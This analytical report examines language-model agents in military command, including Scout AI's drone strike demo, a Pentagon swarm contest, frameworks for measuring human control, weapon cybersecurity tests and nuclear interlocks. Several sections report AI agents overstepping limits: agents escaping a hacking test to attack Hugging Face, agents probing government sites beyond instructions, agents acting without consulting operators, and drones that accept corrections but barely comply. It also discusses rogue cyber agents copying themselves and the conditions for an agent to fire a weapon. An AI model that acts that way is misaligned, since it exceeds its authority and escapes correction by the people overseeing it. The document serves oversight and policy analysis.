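An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools or giving commands to machines. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how an agent built on a language model works. The model reads an order and splits it into smaller tasks. For each task it calls a tool, such as a database search or a command to a sensor, then checks the result and tries something else if it falls short. It keeps a memory of earlier steps and stops when it judges that it has reached the goal.

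The model can direct a vehicle without flying or driving it itself. Fury, made by the California start-up Scout AI, leaves each vehicle's own control software in place. Scout AI (2026) says Fury reads a vehicle's documentation and then writes commands in the format the vehicle already accepts. Engineers therefore don't have to build a link for every new vehicle. But if a vehicle's commands include one that releases a weapon, the agent may be able to send that too, unless something outside the model blocks it.

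New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an example order for Fury, which could send other drones to scout if it found none. Even an order this simple leaves out a lot. For example, the organiser of a charity run might tell an agent in charge of two camera drones and a delivery robot, "Get the water to the crew at the red truck before dark."

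The drones find two red trucks. The agent picks the one with people standing beside it and assumes they are the crew. Then the truck drives off, and the agent has to decide whether the water should follow the truck or stay with the people. The quickest route crosses a road the organiser told it to avoid, so it must also decide whether the deadline matters more than that instruction. It could ask the organiser each time, but it is fairly confident and she is busy, so it carries on without asking.

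These are all reasonable guesses, and the organiser may never learn that the agent made them. The worst result of a wrong guess is that someone goes without a drink. If the robot carried an explosive charge to destroy the truck, choosing between the two red trucks would be target selection, and because the agent did not ask, no person would have made that choice.

### The voice-controlled rifle

In January 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut off access for a hobbyist who had connected one of its models to a motorised rifle and was aiming and firing it by voice. OpenAI's rules prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons.

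The hobbyist told the rifle where to point, so the model had much less to decide than an agent looking for a truck. But a general-purpose model had become part of a firing mechanism without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could stop him because customers reach its models through the company's own servers. It could not have stopped him if he had been running a downloaded model on his own computer. It acted only after he had built a working device.

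### Scout AI's strike on a truck

Scout AI staged a much more ambitious demonstration in central California and publicised it in February 2026. *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, by Jacobs, describes how the agents divided the work. Someone entered an order, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) made a plan. It passed tasks to smaller models with about 10 billion parameters each on a ground vehicle and several drones. Those models gave commands to the software that drove and flew the machines. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and launched the drones. One drone flew into an unarmed truck and detonated an explosive charge.

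Accounts of the human role differ. Scout AI says that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, and that a person stayed "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* describes the test as "an autonomous end-to-end strike mission".

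The commander approved the plan before a drone identified the truck, so the approval covered an attack on whatever the agents took to be the truck in the order. After the drone identified it, Fury redirected the other vehicles and arranged the next steps by itself. Neither Scout AI nor Jacobs mentions a second approval at that stage. If there was none, the supervisor was on the loop rather than in it.

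The demonstration is good evidence that language models can pass an order down to a drone that detonates a charge, but very weak evidence that they do so reliably, because Scout AI chose what to film and one destroyed truck does not give a failure rate. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs military AI to stay competitive, but pointed out how hard it is to verify that such models are reliable and secure when civilian versions still fail at tasks like online shopping. Collin Otis, Scout AI's chief technology officer, said the company designed the software to operate under defined rules of engagement. The company expected to need at least another year to get ready for deployment.

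### The Pentagon's contest for swarm commands

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, opened a $100 million prize contest on 13 January 2026 for an "orchestrator", software that lets one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles by voice, text or touch. Most drones need at least one trained operator each. DIU (2026) set up the contest as a series of increasingly difficult "sprints". Companies had to enter before the first sprint and were eliminated if they failed any. Those that did well could go straight to contracts for putting the software into service.

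According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), companies had until 25 January to apply, had to be ready for testing within ten days of learning they had been selected, and would go through the remaining stages over about six months.

The guidance for companies included sample orders. One, to take up a formation, leaves little to interpret. Another was to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses. A human crew would know from their briefing and rules of engagement. An agent would have to work it out from whatever its operators had told it, possibly with the radio jammed, since the guidance requires the software to keep working when the link is intermittent. The display must also show operators accurately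 whether they are in contact with the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control", which would help them know when an order might not get through.

Most of what is known about the entrants comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reports that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing. OpenAI took part as a partner of two defence companies the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

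Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting, according to *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). How much this limit matters depends on the orders. Translating "turn left" takes little interpretation, but translating "stop anything that crosses the line" means deciding what "stop" and "anything" cover, and another program may then act on that interpretation as if the commander had given it.

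ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators put the entries through live testing and that the Pentagon would publish results once the contest ended. The Pentagon had not announced a winner at that point.

The Pentagon also released a video of what looked like a related test, held on 8 January, in which one lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Under US policy, the drones were semi-autonomous if the operator chose the tanks, as Auterion says, and autonomous if the lead drone did, but the video doesn't show which happened.

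No armed force appears to have said publicly that it uses a language-model agent to command armed vehicles in combat. But Davidovic quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where "kill chain" means the steps from finding a target to attacking it. She also cites the US military's use of language models in its 2026 war with Iran, but that does not mean a model commanded a weapon.

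### Whether an agent displaces human judgment

Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is mainly concerned with agents that combine sensor data and help manage a battle. She accepts that they would be useful. A commander could tell an agent that one of several trucks might be carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent might notice that three cameras had each picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. With older software, programmers would have had to anticipate the request.

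She argues that the features that make agents useful also take decisions away from people. An agent has initiative, so it decides whether its evidence is good enough and whether to consult anyone. It interprets its orders, including any written rule about when to ask for help. It breaks a goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes, and may drift from what the commander meant. It also has memory, so it may treat a seemingly quiet sector as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. Someone who doesn't know what is in that memory can't easily tell whether the agent is showing good judgment or making a mistake.

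She then argues that, at a minimum, a person's judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. If an agent gathered, weighed and selected the evidence, she argues, most of the explanation lies with the agent. She concludes that some agents, especially those that combine data for lethal attacks, cannot meet the requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the draft rules that governments are negotiating.

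Her standard is reasonable, but older software can fail it too. Patriot used fixed rules, and its classification of the Tornado explains much of why the aircraft's crew died. British investigators could examine those rules and conclude that they were too broad. But if an agent weighs the same evidence differently from one day to the next, depending on its memory, investigators may have no such rule to examine. Davidovic is therefore more convincing when she argues that agents make mistakes harder to explain than when she argues that they pose a new threat to human judgment.

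How much judgment an agent displaces also depends on the order. If a commander orders an attack on a specific truck, that choice explains why the truck was hit, even if an agent planned the route. If the order is to keep supplies from reaching a bridge, the agent has to decide which trucks count as supplies. Davidovic says her conclusion applies only to some agents. It is strongest for those that receive broad orders and work for a long time without checking back.

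She argues that the human judgment engineers exercise when they design and test an agent can be too remote to explain a particular strike, since the agent keeps changing its plan. She also doubts that people could supervise agents as they work, because agents make so many decisions so quickly that the supervisor would need another AI system to keep up. Both arguments are plausible, but she has no measurements to support them, such as how many decisions an operator can follow or how many errors one catches. She also acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. Her main example, the battle-management software Lattice, may not use a language model at all.

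One of her own recommendations also weakens the claim that the loss of judgment is unavoidable. She wants some of an agent's controls to operate without a language model interpreting them. If that is possible, a fixed control could block a weapon's release until a person had approved the particular target, regardless of the agent's confidence. Some orders would still be open to misinterpretation, because nobody can list every ambiguous order in advance, but a person would decide whether to attack each target.

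Davidovic thinks an outright ban on such agents is unrealistic. She would rather governments stop treating human approval as the main safeguard, develop better tests, and limit how far removed human judgment can be from the result.

### Scoring control during a mission

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, is more optimistic about keeping agents under control. Sahoo, a research fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, treats human control as something that can rise and fall during a mission and proposes measuring it continuously. The framework covers six ways of losing control:

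| Failure | What goes wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent reads an order differently from how the operator meant it | Match between the intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment | Largest gap between their levels of confidence |
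| Commitment irreversibility | Minor actions add up to something nobody can undo | How much of a set allowance for irreversible actions remains |
| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | One compromised agent triggers defensive reactions in others, and the operator loses the group | Share of agents that respond and behave as ordered |

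Sahoo scores each measurement from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six scores, so a good result on one measure can't offset a bad result on another. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operator checks on the agents more often. Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, all attacks stop and every action needs explicit approval. Below 0.2, the agents go to a preset safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so the agents' own reasoning can't override them.

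Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones wrongly detect an important target nearby, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the false target. The score falls to 0.58, and the drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and by 45 minutes the score is back to 0.86.

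None of these figures come from a real drone or a simulation, and Sahoo says the measures still need to be calibrated against real data. The example is also inconsistent. The correction score is the share of a correction that the agent carries out, divided by a target share. The starting score of 0.92 for a share of 0.92 implies a target of 1, but the disobedient drone's score of 0.67 for a share of 0.4 implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40, at the edge of the level where all attacks stop. In the example as written, the drone ignored most of a direct order without triggering the alert for ignored corrections, which is triggered only below 0.6.

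The test for misread orders has a different weakness, which is that its average score can hide a serious error. Before deployment, operators write down what they mean by a set of sample orders, and evaluators score how closely the agent's reading matches. Sahoo averages these scores, so an agent that understood 99 orders perfectly and completely misread the hundredth would score 0.99, even if the hundredth was an order to cease fire. Measuring misreadings during a mission would be harder, because someone would have to know what the commander meant by each order as it was given.

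Sahoo's limit on irreversible actions would not be enough to control a weapon. Each fully irreversible action, such as sending authorisation to release a weapon, counts as 1, and the agent must pause once its total reaches a limit set by the commander. Each surveillance drone in the example has a limit of 5. An armed drone with the same limit could send five authorisations before having to pause, and even a limit of 1 would allow the first. Agents must also show the commander their planned actions, which gives the commander a chance to intervene, but a weapon would still need an interlock that blocks release before the first shot.

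An enemy could also exploit the safeguards. Sahoo warns that false data could lower the score and make functioning drones stop without anyone shooting at them. A commander who had lost several missions that way would be tempted to loosen the limits.

Even so, scoring control is more useful than asking whether a human is in the loop, because testers can check the score. Repeated trials could show whether a falling score predicts that agents will disobey. If it doesn't, the dashboard could make a commander more confident even though the drones are no safer.

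### Can an agent be kept to preparing options?

Officers and developers reply to Davidovic that an agent can gather information and propose a plan, and a person can decide whether to use force. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when the DIU contest opened, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that person must always understand what the system is doing and why. Commanders already rely on staff officers to collect intelligence and draw up options, and are still considered to be in command.

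Davidovic answers with the example of a police officer who gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor makes the final decision, but she charges an innocent person because she didn't know about the alibi. A commander who sees three options from an agent may likewise have no way of knowing that it discarded a fourth, or left out a report that civilians were nearby. Human staff can also leave things out, but the commander can question them and hold them responsible.

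Her example shows that a person can make the final decision without exercising real judgment, but not that this always happens. A commander with time to look at the original video and ask for other options can still exercise judgment. This is much harder with only a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew had. Whether an agent only prepares options therefore depends partly on how people decide under pressure, which researchers could test.

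They could give trained operators realistic missions in which some of the agent's recommendations contain planted mistakes, such as a misidentified vehicle or a missing report about civilians. Some operators would have ten minutes to decide, some one minute and some ten seconds. A comparison group would work from the same sensor data without an agent. If the operators with an agent still caught most of the mistakes when time was short, that would be good evidence for the officers' position. If they approved nearly everything, the agent would in practice be choosing the targets. The test should also vary the number of vehicles, since the point of the contest is to put one person in charge of many.

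Planted mistakes are necessary because approval records alone can mislead. If an agent is right 98 times out of 100, an operator who approves everything without looking will also be right 98 times.

Testers would also need to check that the agent can't go beyond its role. Using simulated weapons, they could cut the agent's radio link, feed it false data and give it conflicting orders, and look for any weapon release without a person's approval of that particular target. They would need many trials, because even 300 in a row without an unauthorised release would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 in 100.

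According to ExecutiveGov, the contest's evaluators looked at whether the software reduced operators' workload and could work with different kinds of vehicle. Both criteria are sensible, but workload could also fall because operators had stopped checking the agent's recommendations. If the Pentagon publishes the results, the number of mistakes operators caught would be more informative than the amount of work they saved.

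## Weapons reached by hacking

Someone who breaks into a weapon's computers replaces its commander, whereas an AI agent given a vague order is still working from the commander's order, even though it may not do what he wanted. The best public evidence of how hard such a break-in would be comes from the US military's own tests in the 2010s, in which testers took over the computers of many American weapons. No outsider appears to have used that kind of access to fire one.

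### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017, mostly on weapons in the later stages of development. Test teams tried to break into a weapon system and get as far as they could, while evaluators checked whether the operators could keep them out, notice them, respond and recover.

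Nearly every major weapon programme tested in those years had weaknesses that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live and interfere with the system.

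The teams rarely needed advanced skills, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying to break in. By that reasoning, the teams' speed matters less than their success with basic tools. Some weapons were better protected. One kept out remote attackers, but not people who could get physically close to the equipment.

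Operators often failed to notice the test teams that broke into their systems. One team went undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it made no effort to hide. In one test the intrusion alarm worked, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. Even operators who noticed an intrusion could not always deal with it. In one case they tried to block the testers, who easily got around them, and in another they needed outside help to restore the system.

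These results are a problem for any weapon that relies on a human on the loop, because a supervisor can stop a shot only if they know something is wrong and the weapon still responds to their commands.

The officials in charge of the weapons were more confident than the results justified. GAO spoke to nine programme offices, and many officials said their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to lists of security measures they had installed. But testers of one weapon found that its programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Officials blamed contractor error for the rest.

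Some officials also called the tests unrealistic, because the testers had more information about the weapon than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy has no deadline, and that the extra information helps testers imitate a skilled enemy. Their answer is convincing, because most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another team was not allowed to attack the contractor's networks, which the weapon used. Given these limits, the tests probably missed some weaknesses.

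GAO does not report that any team fired a weapon, but it left out details that might identify particular systems, so a team might still have been able to fire one. "Full control" of a weapon system's computers does not necessarily include the ability to launch anything.

### What has improved since 2018

The Pentagon now tests weapons' cybersecurity earlier and has more rules about it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), a follow-up with the same main title, found that the five programmes it examined had done or planned more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. But three of the five had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Contractors only have to deliver what the contract requires, so the Pentagon could not count on getting a secure weapon.

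GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programmes how to write cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 Navy officials said they expected to finish their guidance, which will also cover the Marines, by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

Some programmes still plan to leave cybersecurity testing until late. The Air Force is replacing the engines and cockpit displays of its B-52 bombers, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the programme will run two key tests after production starts. Pentagon guidance recommended running them during development, when there is still time and money to fix any flaws. Programme officials said their plan balanced risk against the urgent need for new engines, and that they would test components in laboratories first.

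The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has also lost staff. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports that even before the cuts the office said testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against cyberattacks and AI. In May 2025 the office was overseeing 173 weapon programmes. It dropped 90 of them after an order from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

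That number overstates the loss of oversight, because some of the 90 programmes had ended or merged with others. GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with problems nobody had recorded, but it had not confirmed a case, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The test office still wants to find cyber weaknesses early, when they are "significantly cheaper and easier to mitigate", as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts it.

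Outsiders may find these problems harder to follow in future. The Pentagon removed the links to the test office's annual reports from its website, citing operational security. But the reports stayed online, and the watchdog group POGO posted its own links to them.

None of this shows whether two testers would now need longer than a day to take over a weapon. The 2018 findings come from tests at least eight years old, so they are not a reliable description of today's weapons. But many weapons stay in service for decades, and GAO warned in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems designed without enough attention to security.

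### Why more connections mean more ways in

Armed forces connect weapons to networks so that a launcher can fire at a target another unit's radar has found, and so that headquarters can warn a crew about friendly aircraft. But an intruder may be able to use any link that carries information into the weapon.

An intruder can also start from another system on the weapon's network. Military networks may connect weapons with supply and personnel systems, which are often less well protected. GAO compares this to the 2013 theft of data on 41 million customers from the American retailer Target. The attackers entered through a company that serviced Target's heating and air conditioning, then reached the payment system, which had no direct connection to the internet.

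A weapon with no internet connection can still take in data through its radio and radar receivers, or from a disc that someone brings on board. Many officials nonetheless took the lack of a connection as a sign that their weapons were safe, and programme offices did not always know every way information entered their systems.

Security fixes also reach weapons slowly. Officials on one programme said they were supposed to install each one within 21 days, but fully testing it could take months, because a change to one part of a weapon may disrupt another. The delay is reasonable, since a faulty update to a missile could kill someone, but it leaves the weapon in service with a weakness the enemy may already know about.

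Cutting the connections would create other dangers, because an isolated crew can more easily mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, as the Patriot crew in Kuwait did. An armed force has to decide which connections are worth the risk and limit what an intruder can reach through them.

### Reaching a computer and firing a weapon

How much an intruder can do depends on which computer they reach. On a computer that holds maintenance records, they might learn which launchers are broken but might not be able to send them commands. On an operator's terminal, they might change what the crew sees. On the computer that controls the launcher, they might be able to send the launch command.

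Even then, the weapon might not fire. It could be unloaded, switched off, or waiting for release consent from equipment the intruder does not control.

Stopping a weapon from working is usually much easier than making it fire. An intruder can stop it by breaking one part that it needs, but firing it requires the computers, the launcher and the missile all to work, and every interlock to allow the shot. In some of the tests GAO reviewed, parts of a weapon system shut down when testers merely scanned it. GAO's main concern was therefore that weapons would fail when troops needed them.

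Separating computers from each other protects them only if the designers have actually built that separation. In 2015 researchers remotely entered an internet-connected part of a Jeep Cherokee, and from there gained control of its brakes and could shut off its engine. The driver would have had no reason to think that the internet-connected part was linked to the brakes or engine.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

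The Pentagon's testers were people, but in 2026 AI agents also broke into organisations without permission. In the most serious known case, in July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

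The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Like many of the weapon operators in the Pentagon's tests, OpenAI did not notice in time to stop it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu news agency. Reuters reported that the company disclosed another hacking incident in September.

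On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The fullest account is an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. Agents also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

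Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information. Hours after its disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen.

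No weapon system appears in any of these accounts, and both of the government agencies involved are civilian. The incidents at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests are good evidence that agents can break into real organisations their developers never meant them to attack, but they happened during tests in which the agents had been given hacking tasks. The agents on government websites had only been asked to collect information, so they are a better guide to what an agent might do when nobody has asked it to hack anything. As far as anyone has confirmed, they did much less than the agents in the hacking tests.

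### The argument about military cyber agents

The cases so far were accidents at companies, but Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry about governments building such agents on purpose. They define a military AI cyber agent as one that plans and carries out cyberattacks entirely by itself, and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of one. This claim is weaker than saying that cyber agents deserve as much attention as physical autonomous weapons, though part of their argument could support the stronger claim.

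An armed drone needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so one that escapes its operators' control can do only limited damage before it stops. Dubber and Lazar compare such a loss of control to an industrial accident. A software agent, however, could copy itself onto computers around the world, and defenders would have to find every copy to be sure it was gone.

They think governments will want these agents because threatening an enemy's electricity, water or fuel puts strong pressure on it. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Governments afraid of falling behind could then use agents they had not finished testing.

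The first of three objections that Dubber and Lazar take seriously is that an agent working alone for a long time would soon make a mistake and fail. They reply that computer networks are easier for software to understand than the physical world, because the data arrives already labelled. They add that two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. This shows that simple malicious software can be very harmful, but not that an agent could keep making good decisions for months.

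Critics also say that defenders would notice a large AI model copying itself. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data that nobody detected in time, and a Pentagon test team similarly copied 100 gigabytes from a weapon system. But unlike a thief, who only has to copy data once, an agent would need to keep running on other people's machines, and the owners might notice the lost computing power. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a model across many distant computers would be slow, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

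Some doubt that an international ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to hide, and governments could not check whether others were complying. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber weapons.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous military cyber agent. They said the least developed ability was carrying an attack through to its goal without human direction. The Hugging Face attack a year later makes that ability much more plausible. It is not evidence that a rogue agent could spread widely and survive attempts to remove it, which is what would make one catastrophic in their argument.

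Dubber and Lazar's comparison also understates the danger from physical weapons. One rogue drone may be like an industrial accident, but an army can put the same faulty software on thousands of drones and launch them together. Drones that choose their own targets have probably already killed people in Ukraine, while nobody is known to have died because of an autonomous cyber agent. They make a good case for more research on cyber agents, but they do not show that the two dangers deserve equal attention.

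Governments can act before settling that comparison. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls for power and water, and storing vital records offline. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers.

### What an agent would need to fire a weapon

The paper is about power stations and water supplies, so it does not explain how a cyber agent would take over a weapon. For an agent to get from a network to lethal actuation by sending the launch command itself, all of these conditions would have to hold:

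| Condition | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent gets into a network connected to the weapon | Agents have broken into civilian organisations, but no weapon network is known to be among them |
| It reaches the computers that control the weapon | Human testers have done this, according to GAO; no AI agent is known to have done it |
| It can send a launch command that the weapon accepts | No known case, by a person or an agent |
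| The weapon is loaded, switched on and able to reach a target | Often true of weapons on duty, but usually up to the crew |
| Every interlock allows the shot, including any release consent | No known case of an intruder getting past these |
| Nobody notices and stops it in time | Operators missed many intrusions in the Pentagon's tests |

Armed forces keep most information about the hacking of weapons secret, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that a step in such an attack is impossible. According to GAO's 2018 summary of its 1996 report, attackers had seized entire defence systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. Those systems could have been anything from supply records to launch controls, and GAO did not suggest in the summary that the attackers could fire a weapon.

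An agent would need every condition to hold, so a weapon's designers could stop it by making sure that at least one always fails. A switch that a person must move by hand, on a circuit that no computer can operate, would block the launch command even if the agent controlled the entire network.

That switch would be much less useful if the agent deceived the person in charge of it. An intruder who could put a false label on a crew's screen, like the one that misled the Patriot crew, might lead the crew to clear the interlock and send the launch command themselves. The Pentagon's testers have shown that an intruder can take over operators' terminals. To protect against this, a crew needs a second source of information that does not pass through the same computers, and enough time to check it.

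## Nuclear launch and the devices that require a human code

Engineers have worked harder to prevent accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons than of any other weapon, because one mistake could destroy a city. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a survey of American methods, distinguishes accidental explosions from deliberate but unauthorised ones. American weapons have different devices for the two dangers, because a secret code may stop a rogue officer but does not protect against lightning or a burning aircraft.

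### Always and never

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to work every time the president orders its use, and never at any other time. Engineers cannot fully satisfy both demands, because every barrier against an unwanted explosion is another part that can fail and block an authorized one.

Suppose a weapon has three independent interlocks. Each wrongly opens in 1 accident out of 1,000, and each sticks shut in 1 real launch out of 100. An accident would get past all three only once in a billion times, but about 3 per cent of ordered launches would fail. With a single interlock only 1 per cent of launches would fail, but 1 accident in 1,000 would get through. (The numbers are invented, and real interlocks are rarely so independent, since one fire can damage all of them.)

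By the start of the 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies in Europe, and a congressional committee was worried about how well they were guarded. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, replied that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They thought readiness mattered more. President Kennedy stopped sending the weapons to allies after reading the committee's report, and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety engineering, began a crash programme to build coded locks. Sandia first called them "prescribed action links". The name later became "permissive action links", which officials hoped the military would like better because it sounded less restrictive.

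### The coded lock and the two-person rule

A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct codes. According to the reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive, it needs two different codes at about the same time, and the military usually changes them on a regular schedule. Requiring two codes enforces the two-person rule, under which no one should be able to arm a nuclear weapon alone.

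The rule applies to the people who carry out an order. An American president can give the order alone, so the lock does not protect against a bad decision by the president.

A coded lock also does not prove that a person entered the code. If the military stored both codes on a computer that could send them to the weapon, software could open the lock as easily as two officers could. The lock keeps people in control only as long as they keep the codes where software cannot reach them.

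### A signal that an accident is unlikely to imitate

A weapon can also go off by accident if electricity reaches its detonators. If a simple burst of voltage were enough to arm it, a short circuit or a lightning strike might arm it. American designers therefore put a barrier called a strong link between the power supply and the detonators. The strong link blocks the current until it receives one particular pattern, known as the unique signal.

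Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes the signal's purpose as communicating an unambiguous intent to detonate. A long pattern is unlikely to occur by chance. A tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads once, but only about one chance in a million of matching a set sequence of 20 tosses. Stray electricity does not behave like a fair coin, so designers also have to choose a pattern that damaged equipment is unlikely to generate. This approach spares them from having to foresee every accident. Sandia wanted the signal to be safe even in what it called "ill-defined abnormal environments", such as a crash that nobody had thought to test.

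A very hot fire might eventually damage the strong link. The weapon therefore also contains weak links, which are parts it needs to detonate. These fail permanently under conditions the strong link can still survive, so the weapon should be unable to detonate by the time a fire has broken through the barrier.

Like release consent on a conventional missile, the pattern protects against faulty software only if part of it must come from outside the program, ideally from something a person does by hand.

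### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union worried more about the "always" half of the problem. Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1970s they began work on Perimeter, a system to ensure that an order would still go out. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

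On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart but did not understand what the launches were for. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, revealed that they had been an exercise of Perimeter, a Soviet system that he said could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead or out of action.

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, described a less automatic system that leaders had to switch on during a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff in Moscow. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, it gave a small crew in a deep bunker the authority to launch. If the crew chose to launch, special missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders by radio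 to the surviving weapons. The system automated the detection of an attack, the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, but people still decided whether to turn it on and whether to fire.

Blair's and Yarynich's accounts are not independent. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article by someone who knew Yarynich says that he cautiously gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, and calls the system "quasi-automatic". Blair's word "automatically" may therefore describe what happened after the bunker crew had acted. But Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, reports that in declassified interviews, some former Soviet officials questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, and others raised the possibility that it needed no human approval at all. Yarynich's version is the most detailed and the most widely accepted, though nobody outside Russia can check it.

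Even in his version, the bunker crew would have had very little information. The sensors measured heat, ground shock, sound, air pressure and radioactivity, and the crew would have been cut off from anyone who could confirm what those readings meant. Like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, they had the authority to decide but depended on a machine for almost everything they knew.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes interviews in Wired magazine in which Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to stop their own leaders from firing too early. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles has only minutes to launch before they land. If he knows that retaliation will happen even if he is killed, he can wait to find out whether the warning is false.

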